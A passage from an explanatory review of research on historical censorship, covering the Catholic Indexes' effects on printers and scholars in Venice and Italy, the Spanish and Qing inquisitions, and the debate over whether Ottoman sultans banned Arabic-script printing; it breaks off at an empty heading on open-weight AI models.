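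The choice of comparison group makes more difference. The main results treat authors whom the University of Paris added in later editions as unaffected. Moving them into the indexed group nearly halves the estimated fall for Paris, to 0.8 points, or 15 per cent, and makes it statistically weak. For Antwerp, the fall grows to 0.8 points, or 27 per cent, and becomes highly significant. Becker and colleagues nonetheless describe these results as very similar to the main ones.

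The margins of error may also be too narrow. The researchers grouped the data by author-city pair, which treats Calvin in Lyon and Calvin in Rouen as independent cases. An Index banned Calvin in both cities at once, so grouping by author would be more cautious.

In the 2021 paper, the researchers used an author's appearance on an earlier Index in another country as an instrumental variable to predict whether the next Index would name that author. This method assumes that the foreign list affected local printing only by influencing the local list. The estimated fall was 2.1 points for Venice instead of 1.4, 4.6 points for Louvain instead of 1.3, and 8.3 points for Antwerp, which is about twice the starting level there. The assumption is doubtful because the circle of cities around Louvain includes Paris, and the Paris ban affected French printers directly. The results support the direction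 of the effect but not its size.

### What the catalogue misses

The catalogue doesn't record smuggling, so a ban that reduced local printing by a quarter could have reduced reading by less. It could also have reduced reading by more, by frightening readers who already owned the books. The data do not show which happened.

Lost books could bias the results in either direction. *On the transmission of texts* (2025) cites an estimate that about 96 per cent of the copies printed in Europe before 1501 have been lost. The losses exaggerate the fall in printing if officials mostly destroyed books printed after an Index, and hide part of it if they mostly destroyed older ones.

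False or missing names cause a similar problem. According to *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print* (2023), printers left their names off about a quarter of all known books and pamphlets up to the eighteenth century, partly because of censorship. The problem most affects the study's results on printing firms.

### Did printers go out of business?

Becker and colleagues also compared printers who had published a soon-to-be-banned author before an Index with printers who had not. In the 2023 draft, the affected printers were 30 to 50 per cent less likely to print anything after the Indexes of Paris, Louvain, Antwerp, Parma and Munich. The estimates for Venice and Rome were not significant. The number of editions the affected printers produced fell by 57 to 83 per cent after every Index except Rome's. The researchers concluded that the bans pushed printers towards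 permitted authors and drove some out of business.

In the 2021 paper, the same comparison gave a fall of only 1.5 to 3 per cent in the chance of printing anything. That paper covered only firms with more than 50 recorded works, whereas the later version included firms with as few as five, and small firms may have been more vulnerable. But the starting levels also differ. In the earlier version, affected firms had a 100 per cent chance of being active before the Index. In the later one, the chance is about 1 per cent, because the data include many periods and places in which a given firm printed nothing.

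The design may also show a fall in affected firms even if the Index had no effect. Suppose that ten firms print a future banned author in the 1530s, and three of them close by the 1550s because of debt or old age, while five new firms open. The new firms count as unaffected because they had printed nothing before the Index. The affected group has shrunk and the unaffected group has grown, so the regression estimates a negative effect of the Index, even though it closed nobody. The researchers reduced this problem by treating widows and heirs as continuing the same firm, but firms also closed for good. A printer who stopped signing books after a ban would also look like a closure. The 30 to 50 per cent figure is therefore much less reliable than the results for authors.

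### Famous people in cities that printed banned authors

The researchers also asked whether censorship drove away talent. For the 2023 draft, they used a database, compiled from Wikipedia and Wikidata, of 32,156 notable people who were born or died in 7,495 European towns between 1450 and 1650. They treated the place of death as the last place of work, and counted anyone who died outside their birthplace as a migrant. A city that doubled its printing of indexed authors had about 3 per cent more notable migrants in the following decade, holding total printing fixed. The link was strongest for academics and came from books in everyday languages, not Latin.

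An earlier analysis in the 2021 paper used 3,670 people from a German biographical dictionary, about 79 per cent of whom had moved. In Catholic cities, printing more indexed authors was associated with more deaths of famous people, though the link was clear only over 50-year periods. There was no link in Protestant cities. This fits the idea that a thinker would notice tolerance more in a Catholic city, where printing a banned author was unusual.

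Becker and colleagues describe this printing as defiance, but their measure starts in 1450, so it includes books printed decades before there was any Index to defy. It may therefore show only that intellectually lively cities printed controversial authors and attracted scholars.

Some of the famous people were banned authors. The study dated each arrival by the person's death, so a reformer who moved to Basel, published there and died ten years later would add to the count of indexed books in one decade and to the count of famous migrants in the next. The researchers found that banned books came before famous arrivals and took this as support for their interpretation, but the migrants may well have arrived first.

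The 2021 paper also reports that cities that defied the Indexes grew faster. A one-standard-deviation increase in a city's share of indexed books was associated with a 7.5 per cent larger population in 1600. However, the formula in the paper subtracts the share after 1550 from the share before it, so a high value would mean that a city had cut back on banned authors, and the result would show that cities that complied grew faster. The formula may just be written incorrectly. The 2023 draft leaves out the analysis of city growth, but its conclusion repeats the claim.

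## What censorship cost publishers, scholars and communities

A ban can cost a publisher more than the sales of the banned book. *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* (Comino, Galasso and Graziano 2024) follows Venice's main publishers through the sixteenth century. After 1559, firms that had printed at least one title that an Index later named published about half as many editions as they would have if they had kept pace with their rivals. Most of the missing editions were of books that no censor had listed.

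### How Venice came to enforce an Index

Venice produced about three-quarters of the books published in Italy, and until the 1540s its government mostly left printers alone. When the pope banned Luther's books in 1520, the Venetians resisted pressure to act. They were able to because they were on good terms with England and with the Schmalkaldic League, a military alliance of German Protestant princes. In 1547 Henry VIII of England died and Emperor Charles V defeated the League. Venice now had no strong friends, and the Ottoman Empire was threatening its trade. That spring it set up a magistracy for heresy, which became the Venetian Inquisition, to win over the pope and the emperor.

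Venice is a good test because publishers could hardly have foreseen these events, so what a firm printed before 1547 reflected its skills and customers rather than fear of the Inquisition.

The Inquisition drew up an Index of banned books in 1549, but the publishers fought it and the authorities never enforced it. The government withdrew a second Index in 1554. But it obeyed a Roman order of 1553 to burn the Talmud, and Jewish printing, which had been a large trade, disappeared from Venice for at least a decade. The printer Giustiniani lost about 24,000 ducats in the burning, according to his son. The first Index that Venice enforced was the Roman one of 1559, which was also the first to cover books that had nothing to do with religion, including works by Boccaccio, Machiavelli and Ariosto.

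For their Venetian estimate, Becker and colleagues took 1549 as the start of the ban. But the Roman Index was in force for about twenty of the thirty years they studied after that date, and it probably accounts for much of the fall they found.

### Eighteen exposed firms and nine others

Comino and colleagues studied 27 family firms that were publishing in Venice both before 1540 and after 1575. They called a firm exposed if, between 1520 and 1547, it printed at least one book later listed in an Index from Rome, Venice, Parma or Milan. Eighteen of the 27 firms were exposed. Banned titles made up only about 3.5 per cent of what these firms printed in those years.

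The researchers used difference-in-differences to compare the two groups' yearly editions from 1537 to 1587. Between 1548 and 1558, when the Inquisition existed but had no working Index, the gap between the groups hardly changed. After 1559 the exposed firms' output fell by 6.6 editions a year relative to the other firms. If the exposed firms had kept their earlier lead, they would have printed about 13.5 editions a year, so the shortfall is 49 per cent. The estimate is imprecise because there are only 27 firms, and the data are compatible with a shortfall of about one to about twelve editions a year.

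This comparison exaggerates the damage to the exposed firms, because their rivals took some of their customers. To separate the two effects, Comino and colleagues compared both groups with 20 publishers in German and Swiss cities, where the authorities did not effectively enforce the Roman Indexes. Relative to these foreign firms, the exposed Venetians lost about 3.1 editions a year and the other Venetians gained about 3.5. Combining these estimates with each group's average output gives a rough picture of the years after 1559:

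| Editions per year, 1559–1587 | Expected without the Index | Actual | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exposed firm (18 firms) | 10.0 | 7.0 | −3.1 |
| Each other firm (9 firms) | 5.6 | 9.0 | +3.5 |
| All 27 firms together | 230 | 207 | −24 |

By this estimate, an exposed firm lost about 30 per cent of its output, and the 27 firms together lost about a tenth. The total leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, and it assumes that Venetian publishing would otherwise have followed the same path as publishing in Basel or Frankfurt. Still, it shows that a large gap between exposed and unexposed firms can go with a much smaller loss for the whole industry.

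The exposed firms also published fewer permitted books. Their shortfall was still 6.3 editions a year when the researchers left out every book that appeared on an Index, and 6.4 when they left out reprints. The shortfall did not vary significantly with the share of a firm's earlier books that the censors later banned, so a firm with one banned title seems to have suffered about as much as a firm with many.

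Comino and colleagues take this as a sign that association with a banned author was enough to damage a publisher. But a firm that printed many books was more likely to have at least one of them end up on an Index, and the exposed firms were the larger ones before 1559. Large firms may have declined even if the Church had not intervened. The steady gap before 1559 is evidence against this, but it cannot rule out that large firms began to decline for other reasons at about the same time.

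### New leaders and short-lived entrants

The three largest publishers in the sample between 1537 and 1546 were Bindoni, Scoto and Nicolini, all of them exposed. By 1578–1587, three unexposed firms, Giunta, Gardane and Rampazetto, had taken their place. After 1559 an exposed firm's market share fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to unexposed firms, a large drop given that the average share among 27 firms is under four per cent.

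Exposed firms also closed about 38 years earlier than the others, after controlling for each firm's starting date and size. This estimate is based on 27 firms and has a standard error of 13 years. As a check, Comino and colleagues looked at 12 firms that closed before 1559. Those that had printed books soon to be banned lasted about as long as the rest, which suggests that printing such books was associated with early closure only once an Index was in force.

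New firms entered the market at a rate of 5.5 a year up to 1559 and seven a year afterwards. The whole increase came from firms that lasted less than three years, whose number almost doubled. These short-lived firms were concentrated in Italian-language literature, which established publishers were leaving. They may have been gambling on risky titles that older firms no longer wanted, or serving markets too small to support a business for long.

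### Italian literature and new authors

Religious books made up 46 per cent of the banned titles that the sampled firms had printed, and literature 37 per cent. Literature nonetheless suffered more. The researchers sorted every edition into one of 35 subjects and repeated the comparison for each group of subjects:

| Subject group | Change in exposed firms' editions after 1559, per firm, subject and year |
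|---|---|
| Literature, all languages | −0.32 |
| Literature in Italian and other vernaculars | −0.26 |
| Literature in Latin | −0.06 (weak) |
| Religion | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Education and science | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Music, cookery and other subjects | −0.09 (not significant) |

Across the city, the average literary subject fell from about ten new editions a year to about five, while the average for other subjects stayed at about five. The historian Paul Grendler had argued that publishers turned to devotional books instead. Comino and colleagues found little support for this, but their subject labels do not separate orthodox religious books from heretical ones, so a fall in heretical books could hide a rise in orthodox ones.

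Among the 2,764 literary books in the sample, those from exposed firms also became less likely after 1559 to be by living authors. The decline came entirely from authors whom no Index had named. It was strongest among writers publishing in Venice for the first time, especially those who had already published a lot in other cities. Established authors could choose their printer, so they may have avoided firms with a bad name. Publishers worried about future bans would also have preferred writers whose work had already passed the censors. The data do not show whether the authors or the firms caused the decline.

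Lost editions are probably a small problem for Venice, because the researchers matched more than 90 per cent of the titles on the Indexes to surviving books.

### A model of Italian scholarship

While the Venetian study measures what publishers printed over a few decades, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied scholarship over two centuries in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. They listed the members of Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750, found 2,944 with at least one surviving publication, and checked each against the Indexes. They measured a scholar's quality by the number of publications in WorldCat, a catalogue of library holdings worldwide. This count includes every edition, even those printed after the author's death.

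| Period | Median publications per scholar: Italy | Europe as a whole | Great Britain and Ireland | Italian scholars with a banned work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 27 | 15 | 7% |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 53 | 77 | 11% |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 61 | 146 | 8% |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 59 | 210 | 7% |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 51 | 137 | 5% |

Censors condemned old books as well as new ones, which is why the list includes scholars who died before any Index existed. At first they censored the most productive scholars. Among scholars active in 1470–1539, those censored had a median of nearly 1,200 publications, compared with 93 for all Italian scholars. By 1680–1749 the medians were about 170 and 27. Blasutto and de la Croix accept that the gap may have narrowed both because the most talented scholars moved to safer subjects and because the Church changed its targets.

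To estimate what Italy would have produced without censorship, they built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the last. They call books that offended the Church's ideology revolutionary and the rest compliant. It works as follows:

1. Each scholar buys a number of books that depends on the average income of the time. Some are revolutionary and some compliant, in the proportions that printers have made available.
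2. The scholar keeps the best idea from each kind, adds a new one, and drafts two books, one revolutionary and one compliant. Better reading leads to better drafts.
3. A printer compares the two drafts and publishes the more valuable one. Customers pay about half as much for a revolutionary book of the same quality, so it has to be much better to win. Printers then stay with the kind of book they have chosen.
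4. The printed books become the reading of the next generation.
5. Once the Church has paid the cost of setting up a censorship system, it removes a fixed share of the revolutionary books before the next generation can read them.

So it is the printers who choose between the two kinds of work, and the scholars' output follows from that choice. The choice feeds on itself. If revolutionary books are slightly more common, the next generation reads more of them and writes better ones, so printers choose them more often. The equations of the model reduce to a short rule. If r is the number of revolutionary books printed for every compliant one, and β is the share that the Church removes, then

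r in the next period = (1 − β) × r²

Without censorship, revolutionary books gradually take over if they make up more than half of all books (r > 1) and die out if they make up less. The researchers estimated that the Church removed 18 per cent of revolutionary books (β), which raises this tipping point to about 55 per cent. Censorship at that rate would therefore turn a society between 50 and 55 per cent away from new ideas it would otherwise have moved towards.

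This is where the model places Italy. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate that revolutionary authors were 52 per cent of the total in 1470–1539 and 29 per cent in 1680–1749, and that they would have reached 62 per cent without censorship. Starting the rule at 51.5 per cent reproduces all three figures:

| Share of revolutionary authors | With censorship | Without censorship | Without censorship, starting at 49% |
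|---|---|---|---|
| 1470–1539 | 52% | 52% | 49% |
| 1540–1609 | 48% | 53% | 48% |
| 1610–1679 | 41% | 56% | 46% |
| 1680–1749 | 29% | 62% | 42% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on the starting share of revolutionary authors. If that share had been 49 per cent, it would have fallen even if the Church had never banned a book. Nobody counted revolutionary authors in 1500, so the 52 per cent comes from fitting the model to the share of scholars whom the Church censored and to the number of publications. A small error in the fit could therefore change the result a great deal.

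### What the 43 per cent means

Blasutto and de la Croix conclude that, without censorship, the average log publication per scholar in Italy would have been 43 per cent higher in 1680–1749. In their model the average is 4.2 with censorship and 6.0 without, so censorship lowered it by 30 per cent. In a 2022 draft of the same work, they reported a 34 per cent reduction. But they also described the 9 per cent effect of falling incomes as a reduction in one place and as the gain from avoiding that fall in another, so the two versions may not measure the change from the same base.

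The 43 per cent increase is also in the logarithm of a scholar's publications, which rises from 4.2 (about 67 publications) to 6.0 (about 400). The model therefore implies that a typical scholar would have left six times as many publications without Church censorship, a far larger effect than "43 per cent" suggests. The model overestimates the actual average logarithm for the period, which was 3.4, or about 30 publications. The researchers fitted it to the median and the 75th percentile, not to the average.

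The finding that half the loss came from people switching fields also needs care, because it depends on how two overlapping effects are divided. The total loss is 1.82 on the log scale. If censorship had only made books of each kind worse, the loss would have been 1.24. If it had only moved authors from revolutionary to compliant work, the loss would have been 1.50. These add up to more than the total because, once revolutionary books have become worse, less is lost when authors stop writing them. Blasutto and de la Croix divided the overlap in proportion to the two separate effects, which attributes 45 per cent of the loss to the decline in quality and 55 per cent to switching.

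The career of Michelangelo Ricci, a capable seventeenth-century Roman mathematician, shows what switching could look like. He gave up mathematics for canon law and became an authority on it. The danger of a subject could also change within a lifetime. In 1533 Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun and liked it, and senior clergy urged Copernicus to publish. In 1616 the Church declared the theory heretical, and it kept his work on the Index until 1846.

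### Other explanations for Italy's decline

Italian income per head also fell by about 20 per cent after the fifteenth century, as trade moved to Atlantic ports. The model includes income because poorer scholars buy fewer books. If income had stayed constant, the average log publication in 1680–1749 would have been 12 per cent higher, about a quarter of the estimated effect of censorship. Plague shortened scholars' lives, but life expectancy had recovered by 1680 and publications had not. The urban population fell by at most 7.7 per cent between 1600 and 1650, and passed its old level by 1750.

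These checks cover only the causes that the researchers could model. Historians have also blamed the power of the guilds. *Nepotism vs. intergenerational transmission of human capital in Academia (1088–1800)* links the weaker output of Catholic universities to differences in nepotism and in what fathers taught their sons. Almost half of the scholars at Catholic institutions in its data had no publications, compared with 13 per cent at Protestant ones. Blasutto and de la Croix left out unpublished scholars, who therefore do not lower their averages directly. But a university that appointed professors' sons for their names may also have appointed weaker scholars who published a little, and the model would count the resulting decline as an effect of censorship.

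Assuming a constant rate of censorship, β, raises a similar problem. The share of Italian scholars with banned works fell from 11 to 5 per cent. Because β is fixed, the whole decline in the model comes from fewer scholars writing revolutionary books, but the censors may have become less strict.

Several results support the model. It correctly predicted the quality of censored and uncensored authors, which was not used to fit it. With censorship removed and the starting level of knowledge lowered to match Britain's, it roughly reproduced Britain's rise. Versions with uneven enforcement, self-censorship, a changing rate of censorship or different samples gave gains of 27 to 59 per cent. The comparison between countries also fits, since the median number of publications fell from 47 to six in Spain and Portugal, where the Inquisition was severe, but stayed at around 60 or above in Catholic France,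 where Roman bans had little force. The study makes it likely that censorship harmed Italian scholarship, but the estimated size of the effect depends as much on the model's structure as on the data.

### Punishing people in Spain and China

An Index removed books, often without harm to their authors. The poet John Barclay, whose satire on Jesuit schools put him on the list in 1608, moved to Rome in 1616 at the pope's invitation and lived there until he died. Bernardino Ciaffoni had been dead for 17 years when the Church banned his work in 1701. An inquisition, by contrast, put people on trial, and the effects on their neighbours could last even longer.

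Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The long-run effects of religious persecution*, collected records of more than 67,000 trials that the Spanish Inquisition held between 1480 and 1820. Spanish municipalities where the Inquisition had a stronger presence have lower economic performance, less education and less trust today. Vidal-Robert (2014), in *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition*, had earlier used a smaller set of records covering seven regions and 947 municipalities. He found that an additional thousand trials in a region or province was associated with urbanisation rates 3 to 5 per cent lower.

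The main doubt is whether the places the inquisitors chose already differed from the rest. *Extraordinarily, the effects of the Spanish Inquisition linger to this day*, published in The Conversation, says that the early focus on Jews, and later on Protestants, led the Inquisition to target better-educated groups. If so, the places that suffered most should have started ahead, and their poverty today is harder to explain by the choice of targets. But it also means that a town may have declined either because its people learned to keep quiet and distrust each other or because it lost its most educated families. Two centuries of wars and migration since the last trials may also have affected the results, and Zhao's point about the resemblance of neighbouring places applies here too.

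China's Qing emperors persecuted people they suspected of hostility to the state. Xue and Koyama (2019), in *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital*, studied the cases between 1661 and 1788, which historians call literary inquisitions. They used difference-in-differences to compare prefectures, the districts within provinces, before and after a case. In an average prefecture, exposure to persecution reduced the number of local charities by 38 per cent. People in the affected prefectures are also less trusting today.

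The number of charities is a proxy for social capital, the attitudes and norms that help people cooperate. But if the founders were mostly educated local elites, whom the persecutions threatened, the number could have fallen because they withdrew from public life, even if ordinary people trusted each other as much as before. Separately, the parallel-trends assumption would fail if officials found more to suspect in places that were already in trouble.

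Other evidence suggests that educated people did withdraw. Koyama and Xue (2015), in *The Literary Inquisition*, matched affected prefectures with similar ones and found that fewer people took the civil service examinations after a persecution. They also found lower literacy in the 1982 census. They suggest this was because communities provided less basic schooling when fewer families prepared sons for the examinations, which left the next generation with fewer teachers.

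### Vague rules and unlisted books

In each case, the losses went beyond what the authorities had condemned. Venetian firms published fewer unlisted novels and poems, and Chinese prefectures lost charities that had broken no rule. One reason may be that people could not tell what was prohibited. Rule VII of the 1564 Index forbade immoral and obscene books without defining either term. Other books could go on sale once a censor had removed the offending passages, but nobody could predict how long that would take. The historian Horatio Brown wrote in 1891 that many books had been suppressed because of "the presence of a single word which might raise a scruple".

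The pattern in Venice fits this explanation. Heretical treatises were easier to recognise than indecent poems, and exposed firms retreated furthest from Italian literature, where judgement was most subjective. Exposed firms that had specialised in vernacular books also declined more than those that had mostly printed in Latin. But Comino and colleagues describe two other mechanisms that would produce much the same pattern. Firms built up skills, customers and contacts in one kind of book and could not easily move to another. A banned author could also damage a publisher's reputation in a society where the Church required Catholics to denounce anyone who owned or sold forbidden works. The researchers found historical evidence for all three mechanisms but could not measure their effects separately.

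Censorship can cause heavy losses even when the rules are clear. The clear order to burn the Talmud ended Jewish printing in Venice for at least ten years. In the model of Italian scholarship, nobody is uncertain or afraid, yet removing 18 per cent of revolutionary books is enough to turn printers away from them.

When Rome issued a new Index in 1596, with more than a thousand prohibitions, Venetian publishers objected to rules that would have let local churchmen ban titles not on the list. The Republic took up their case, and their arguments prevailed in the agreement it signed with Rome. The Church's control over the Venetian press weakened during the seventeenth century, and Venetian firms eventually began to print banned books again.

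## The Ottoman Empire and the delay of Arabic-script printing

The Indexes forbade particular books and authors, but printers in the Ottoman Empire hardly used Arabic script at all for almost three centuries. Muslims there wrote Arabic, Persian and Ottoman Turkish in Arabic letters, yet none of them ran a press to print books in those letters until the 1720s. Many histories attribute this to a ban, reporting that Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in 1485 on pain of death and that his son Selim I renewed the order in 1515. A Princeton newsletter (2009) still listed the two edicts as an official cause of the lack of Muslim presses, but nobody has found either edict.

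### Presses in other scripts

Other communities in the Empire were printing from the fifteenth century. According to Sabev's *The Müteferrika Press* (2025), the brothers David and Samuel ben Nahmias set up a Hebrew press in Istanbul in 1493, soon after Spain expelled its Jews. Abgar of Tokat, an Armenian who had learned the craft in Venice, printed six books in the city between 1567 and 1569. Sabev knows of no document showing that these communities needed the sultan's permission. The authorities did intervene when rival churches quarrelled. In 1628 the janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, destroyed a Greek press after Jesuit missionaries, supported by the French embassy, complained about it. In 1701 officials closed an Armenian press that printed Catholic books but left the other Armenian presses alone.

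There is better evidence for a narrower restriction, which barred non-Muslims from using Arabic type. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers could not use it. In 1634 the Jewish book collector Jacob Roman planned a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin, and said he would have to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters because the Turks did not want Arabic type. The restriction did not last everywhere, since a Christian press at Aleppo printed religious books in Arabic from 1706 to 1711.

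### Where the story of the ban came from

The historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story of the two edicts to European writers. The earliest was the French priest André Thevet, who wrote in 1584 that Bayezid had forbidden the Turks in 1483 to use printed books, on pain of death, and that Selim had confirmed the order in 1515. Thevet gave no source. Later writers moved the first edict to 1485 and changed the crime from using printed books to printing them.

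Thevet was a poor witness. The historian Ann Blair (2023) noted that he knew no Arabic and that the real author of one of his travel books sued him. Thevet's passage also claims that Armenians wrote their books only by hand, although Abgar had printed in Istanbul 15 years earlier. Schwartz argued that the story survived because it was useful to European writers, who used it to explain the East's supposed inferiority, and to nineteenth-century Ottoman historians, who used it to present printing as the start of a modern age.

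She found two surviving decrees on printing, and neither bans it. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because people were seizing their goods. In 1727 Ahmed III licensed the first Muslim press. Count Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who spoke Turkish and had lived among the janissaries as a prisoner of war, denied that any ban existed.

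The case against the edicts is strong but incomplete. A Turkish historian pointed out in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553, so a colleague who mentioned the ban could not have seen it there. But this also means that its absence from the archives does not prove that Bayezid never issued it. Pearse (2009), in *Printing banned by Islam?*, reviewed Schwartz's evidence and concluded that printing was in effect banned, whatever the ban's legal form, because the Ottomans had repeatedly turned down foreigners' proposals for presses.

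The decree of 1727 can support either view. It promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, which some historians take as a sign that the sultan was lifting a prohibition. But it mentions no earlier prohibition, and it attributes the shortage of books to wars and careless copying.

### İbrahim Müteferrika's licence

İbrahim Müteferrika was a convert to Islam from Transylvania who began by printing maps. His partner, Mehmed Said Efendi, had visited Paris with his father's embassy in 1720–21. Sixteen senior religious officials praised Müteferrika's treatise on the benefits of printing. The chief mufti, the Empire's highest religious authority, ruled that printing was lawful if educated proofreaders checked the text.

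The sultan's licence covered dictionaries and books on subjects such as history, medicine, astronomy, geography and logic, but excluded Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentaries on the Qur'an. Sabev considers this the only possible compromise at the time, because it left the copyists their monopoly on religious texts. The first book, a dictionary, came out in 1729, and the press issued 16 titles before it closed in 1747. Later printers issued about as many more by 1800. Ayalon, in *The Arabic Print Revolution*, dates the real beginning of printing in the Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts of the Empire to the nineteenth century.

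There may have been earlier attempts. *Did the Ottomans Print Arabic-Script Texts Before the 18th Century?* (2025) describes poll-tax receipts from the 1690s printed from carved blocks. The government may have ordered them, or forgers may have made them.

### Tax revenue against legitimacy

The economists Metin Coşgel, Thomas Miceli and Jared Rubin attribute the delay to the sultan's interest in tax revenue. Their study, *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (2010), published in the *Journal of Comparative Economics* in 2012, starts by contrasting printing with firearms. The Ottomans learned of firearms in the 1380s, the janissaries were using them within a few decades, and most janissaries carried them by the middle of the sixteenth century. A general dislike of foreign inventions would not explain why the Ottomans adopted guns so quickly and printing so late.

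In the model, the ruler wants as much revenue as possible. He collects more when people believe he has the right to rule, or when they fear his soldiers, and the economists call both of these legitimacy. A new technology raises the output he can tax, but it can also strengthen or weaken the people who supply his legitimacy:

ruler's revenue = β₀e^(γθ) × S₀θ

Here S₀ is taxable output without the technology, and β₀ is the ruler's original share of it. θ is how far he lets people use the technology, from 1 (not at all) to θ* (without restriction). γ is the technology's effect on his legitimacy, positive if it strengthens it and negative if it weakens it. If γ is greater than −1/θ*, he does best by allowing unrestricted use. If γ is below −1, he does best by suppressing the technology. In between, he does best by allowing partial use, at θ = −1/γ.

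Suppose that unrestricted use would double taxable output, so θ* = 2. The table sets the ruler's revenue from total suppression at 100:

| Effect on legitimacy (γ) | Revenue with unrestricted use | Ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthens it (+0.2) | 244 | Allow everything |
| Weakens it slightly (−0.3) | 148 | Allow everything |
| Weakens it more (−0.7) | 99 | Allow some uses, for a revenue of 106 |
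| Weakens it greatly (−1.2) | 60 | Suppress |

In the last row the country is twice as productive, but the ruler can collect only 30 per cent of his former share, so he is better off if the country stays poorer.

Coşgel and colleagues place guns in the first row because firearms helped the sultan conquer and hold land and made his soldiers better at collecting taxes. They argue that printing in Arabic script belongs near the bottom because the sultan depended on religious scholars. Preachers delivered the Friday sermon in his name, and a sixteenth-century chief mufti ruled that the sultan could take up to half the harvest as a tithe instead of the customary tenth. The scholars' authority rested on teaching in person. A student had to read a text aloud to his teacher and show that he understood it before he could teach it himself. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars.

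The economists put European rulers in the second row because by 1450 these rulers were less dependent on the Church, and universities had already broken its hold on book production. Enforcement was also easier in the Ottoman Empire, because banning a typeface is simpler than checking titles one by one, and because European printers could move to another state.

The model also has to explain why the sultan allowed Arabic-script printing in 1727. By then the religious hierarchy had lost much of its standing. Corruption had spread, and 12 of the 42 chief muftis of the seventeenth century came from five families. Meanwhile, the sultans increasingly relied on local notables to collect taxes and keep order. The notables' influence did not depend on controlling knowledge, so printing threatened the ruler less.

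This is an interpretation of history, not a causal estimate. Coşgel and colleagues did not measure γ for either technology. They give good reasons, including the Reformation, to think that printing would have weakened the scholars. But the only evidence that it would have weakened them enough to justify a ban is the supposed ban itself. They acknowledge doubts about the edicts and rely instead on the 1727 decree and the lack of Arabic-script books printed in the Empire.

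The licence fits the model's middle case well, since it allowed secular books and kept religious ones for scholars and copyists. The decree of 1588 is harder to fit, because a sultan who feared Arabic print would have had little reason to protect merchants who imported it, unless he expected few people to buy the books.

### Readers, scribes and type

The Medici press in Rome printed works by Muslim scholars in the 1590s, including Avicenna's medical textbook and a commentary on Euclid, but few people bought them. In Istanbul in the 1670s, the French scholar Antoine Galland saw a copy of the Avicenna that a bookseller had long been unable to sell, although it was much cheaper than the manuscript version. An eighteenth-century inventory listed 810 copies of the Avicenna and 1,967 of the Euclid still in storage in Florence.

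These were foreign editions of a few scholarly works, so their failure does not show that a local press would have failed. Coşgel and colleagues argue that the Qur'an would have sold well, as the Bible did in Europe despite low literacy. But many Muslims objected to a printed Qur'an because they expected the text in handwriting and because European editions were full of errors. The first official Ottoman printing of the Qur'an, in 1874, used lithography, which reproduces a handwritten page.

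Sabev argues that manuscripts met most needs. Scholars and students copied texts for themselves, endowed libraries lent books, and dealers sold second-hand copies. Many people learned by listening and memorising. Copying by hand worked badly for maps and charts, which may be why Müteferrika began with them.

Copyists also had their livelihoods to protect. Marsigli wrote that the Turks refused offers of presses for the copyists' sake, and he estimated that Istanbul had 90,000 copyists, which is surely too high. Baron Joseph von Petrasch reported in 1747 that a plan for a press under Mehmed IV (reigned 1648–1687) had failed because scribes and scholars opposed it. He added that no law prohibited the press.

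Type was another obstacle, because Arabic letters join up and change shape with their position in a word, so a printer needed many more pieces. The writer Anton Howes, in an essay quoted in Language Hat's *Did the Ottomans Ban Print?*, compares a European type case about three feet wide, with some 150 compartments, to an early Ottoman one 18 feet wide, with about 900, which the typesetter had to walk up and down to fill a page. Printers in Rome and Aleppo managed this, but the extra cost would have mattered more where few customers wanted printed books.

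A shortage of skilled printers is a weaker explanation. Müteferrika claimed that statesmen had often considered a press but could find nobody who knew how to print. Yet Jewish and Armenian printers had worked in Istanbul for generations, and he employed some of them.

The evidence favours these obstacles over an edict from the sultan as the explanation for the delay. Imported books were legal in 1588 but sold badly, and after 1727 a licensed press produced about one title a year. Coşgel and colleagues attribute the slow start to Müteferrika's monopoly and the exclusion of religious books, which the government lifted in 1802. But the growth they document came after 1831, when the state founded a press for its official newspaper. Six new presses opened in the following decade and published 278 books. Schwartz found in *Meaningful Mediums* that government printing also came first in Cairo, beginning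 in the 1820s, and that private commercial presses followed in the 1850s.

The rulers were still partly responsible for the delay. Müteferrika thought he needed permission to print, and non-Muslims apparently could not print in Arabic letters in Istanbul. The legitimacy model may explain why the sultans did little to overcome resistance from scribes and scholars, even if they never issued a general ban. Schwartz objects to asking why the Ottomans did not print, because the question assumes that every society should have followed Europe. She would rather ask how people in each place used manuscripts and print.

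### What the delay cost

Historians generally put literacy in the Ottoman Empire at 2 to 3 per cent around 1800, compared with 10 to 30 per cent in Western Europe in the sixteenth century. Coşgel and colleagues, who cite these figures, caution that there are no systematic studies. The delay in printing may partly explain the gap, since cheap books encourage people to learn to read, but low literacy would also have made printing less profitable. Workers in Istanbul also earned much less than those in north-western Europe, but they already did around 1500, too early for the lack of Arabic-script printing to be the main reason.

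Coşgel and colleagues assume that printing would have raised Ottoman output and cite European research such as Dittmar's study of city growth. Estimates for European cities cannot be applied to the Ottoman Empire, which had fewer readers, more expensive type and a large manuscript trade.

A single country's delay gives researchers no comparison group. They could compare Ottoman Muslims with the Jewish and Armenian communities, who had presses earlier, but these groups also differed in their schools, occupations and contacts abroad. The delay may have greatly harmed the Empire, but none of these figures can separate its effect from those of the poverty and low literacy that helped cause it.

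## Open-weight models in 2026: capability, copies and proposed restrictions

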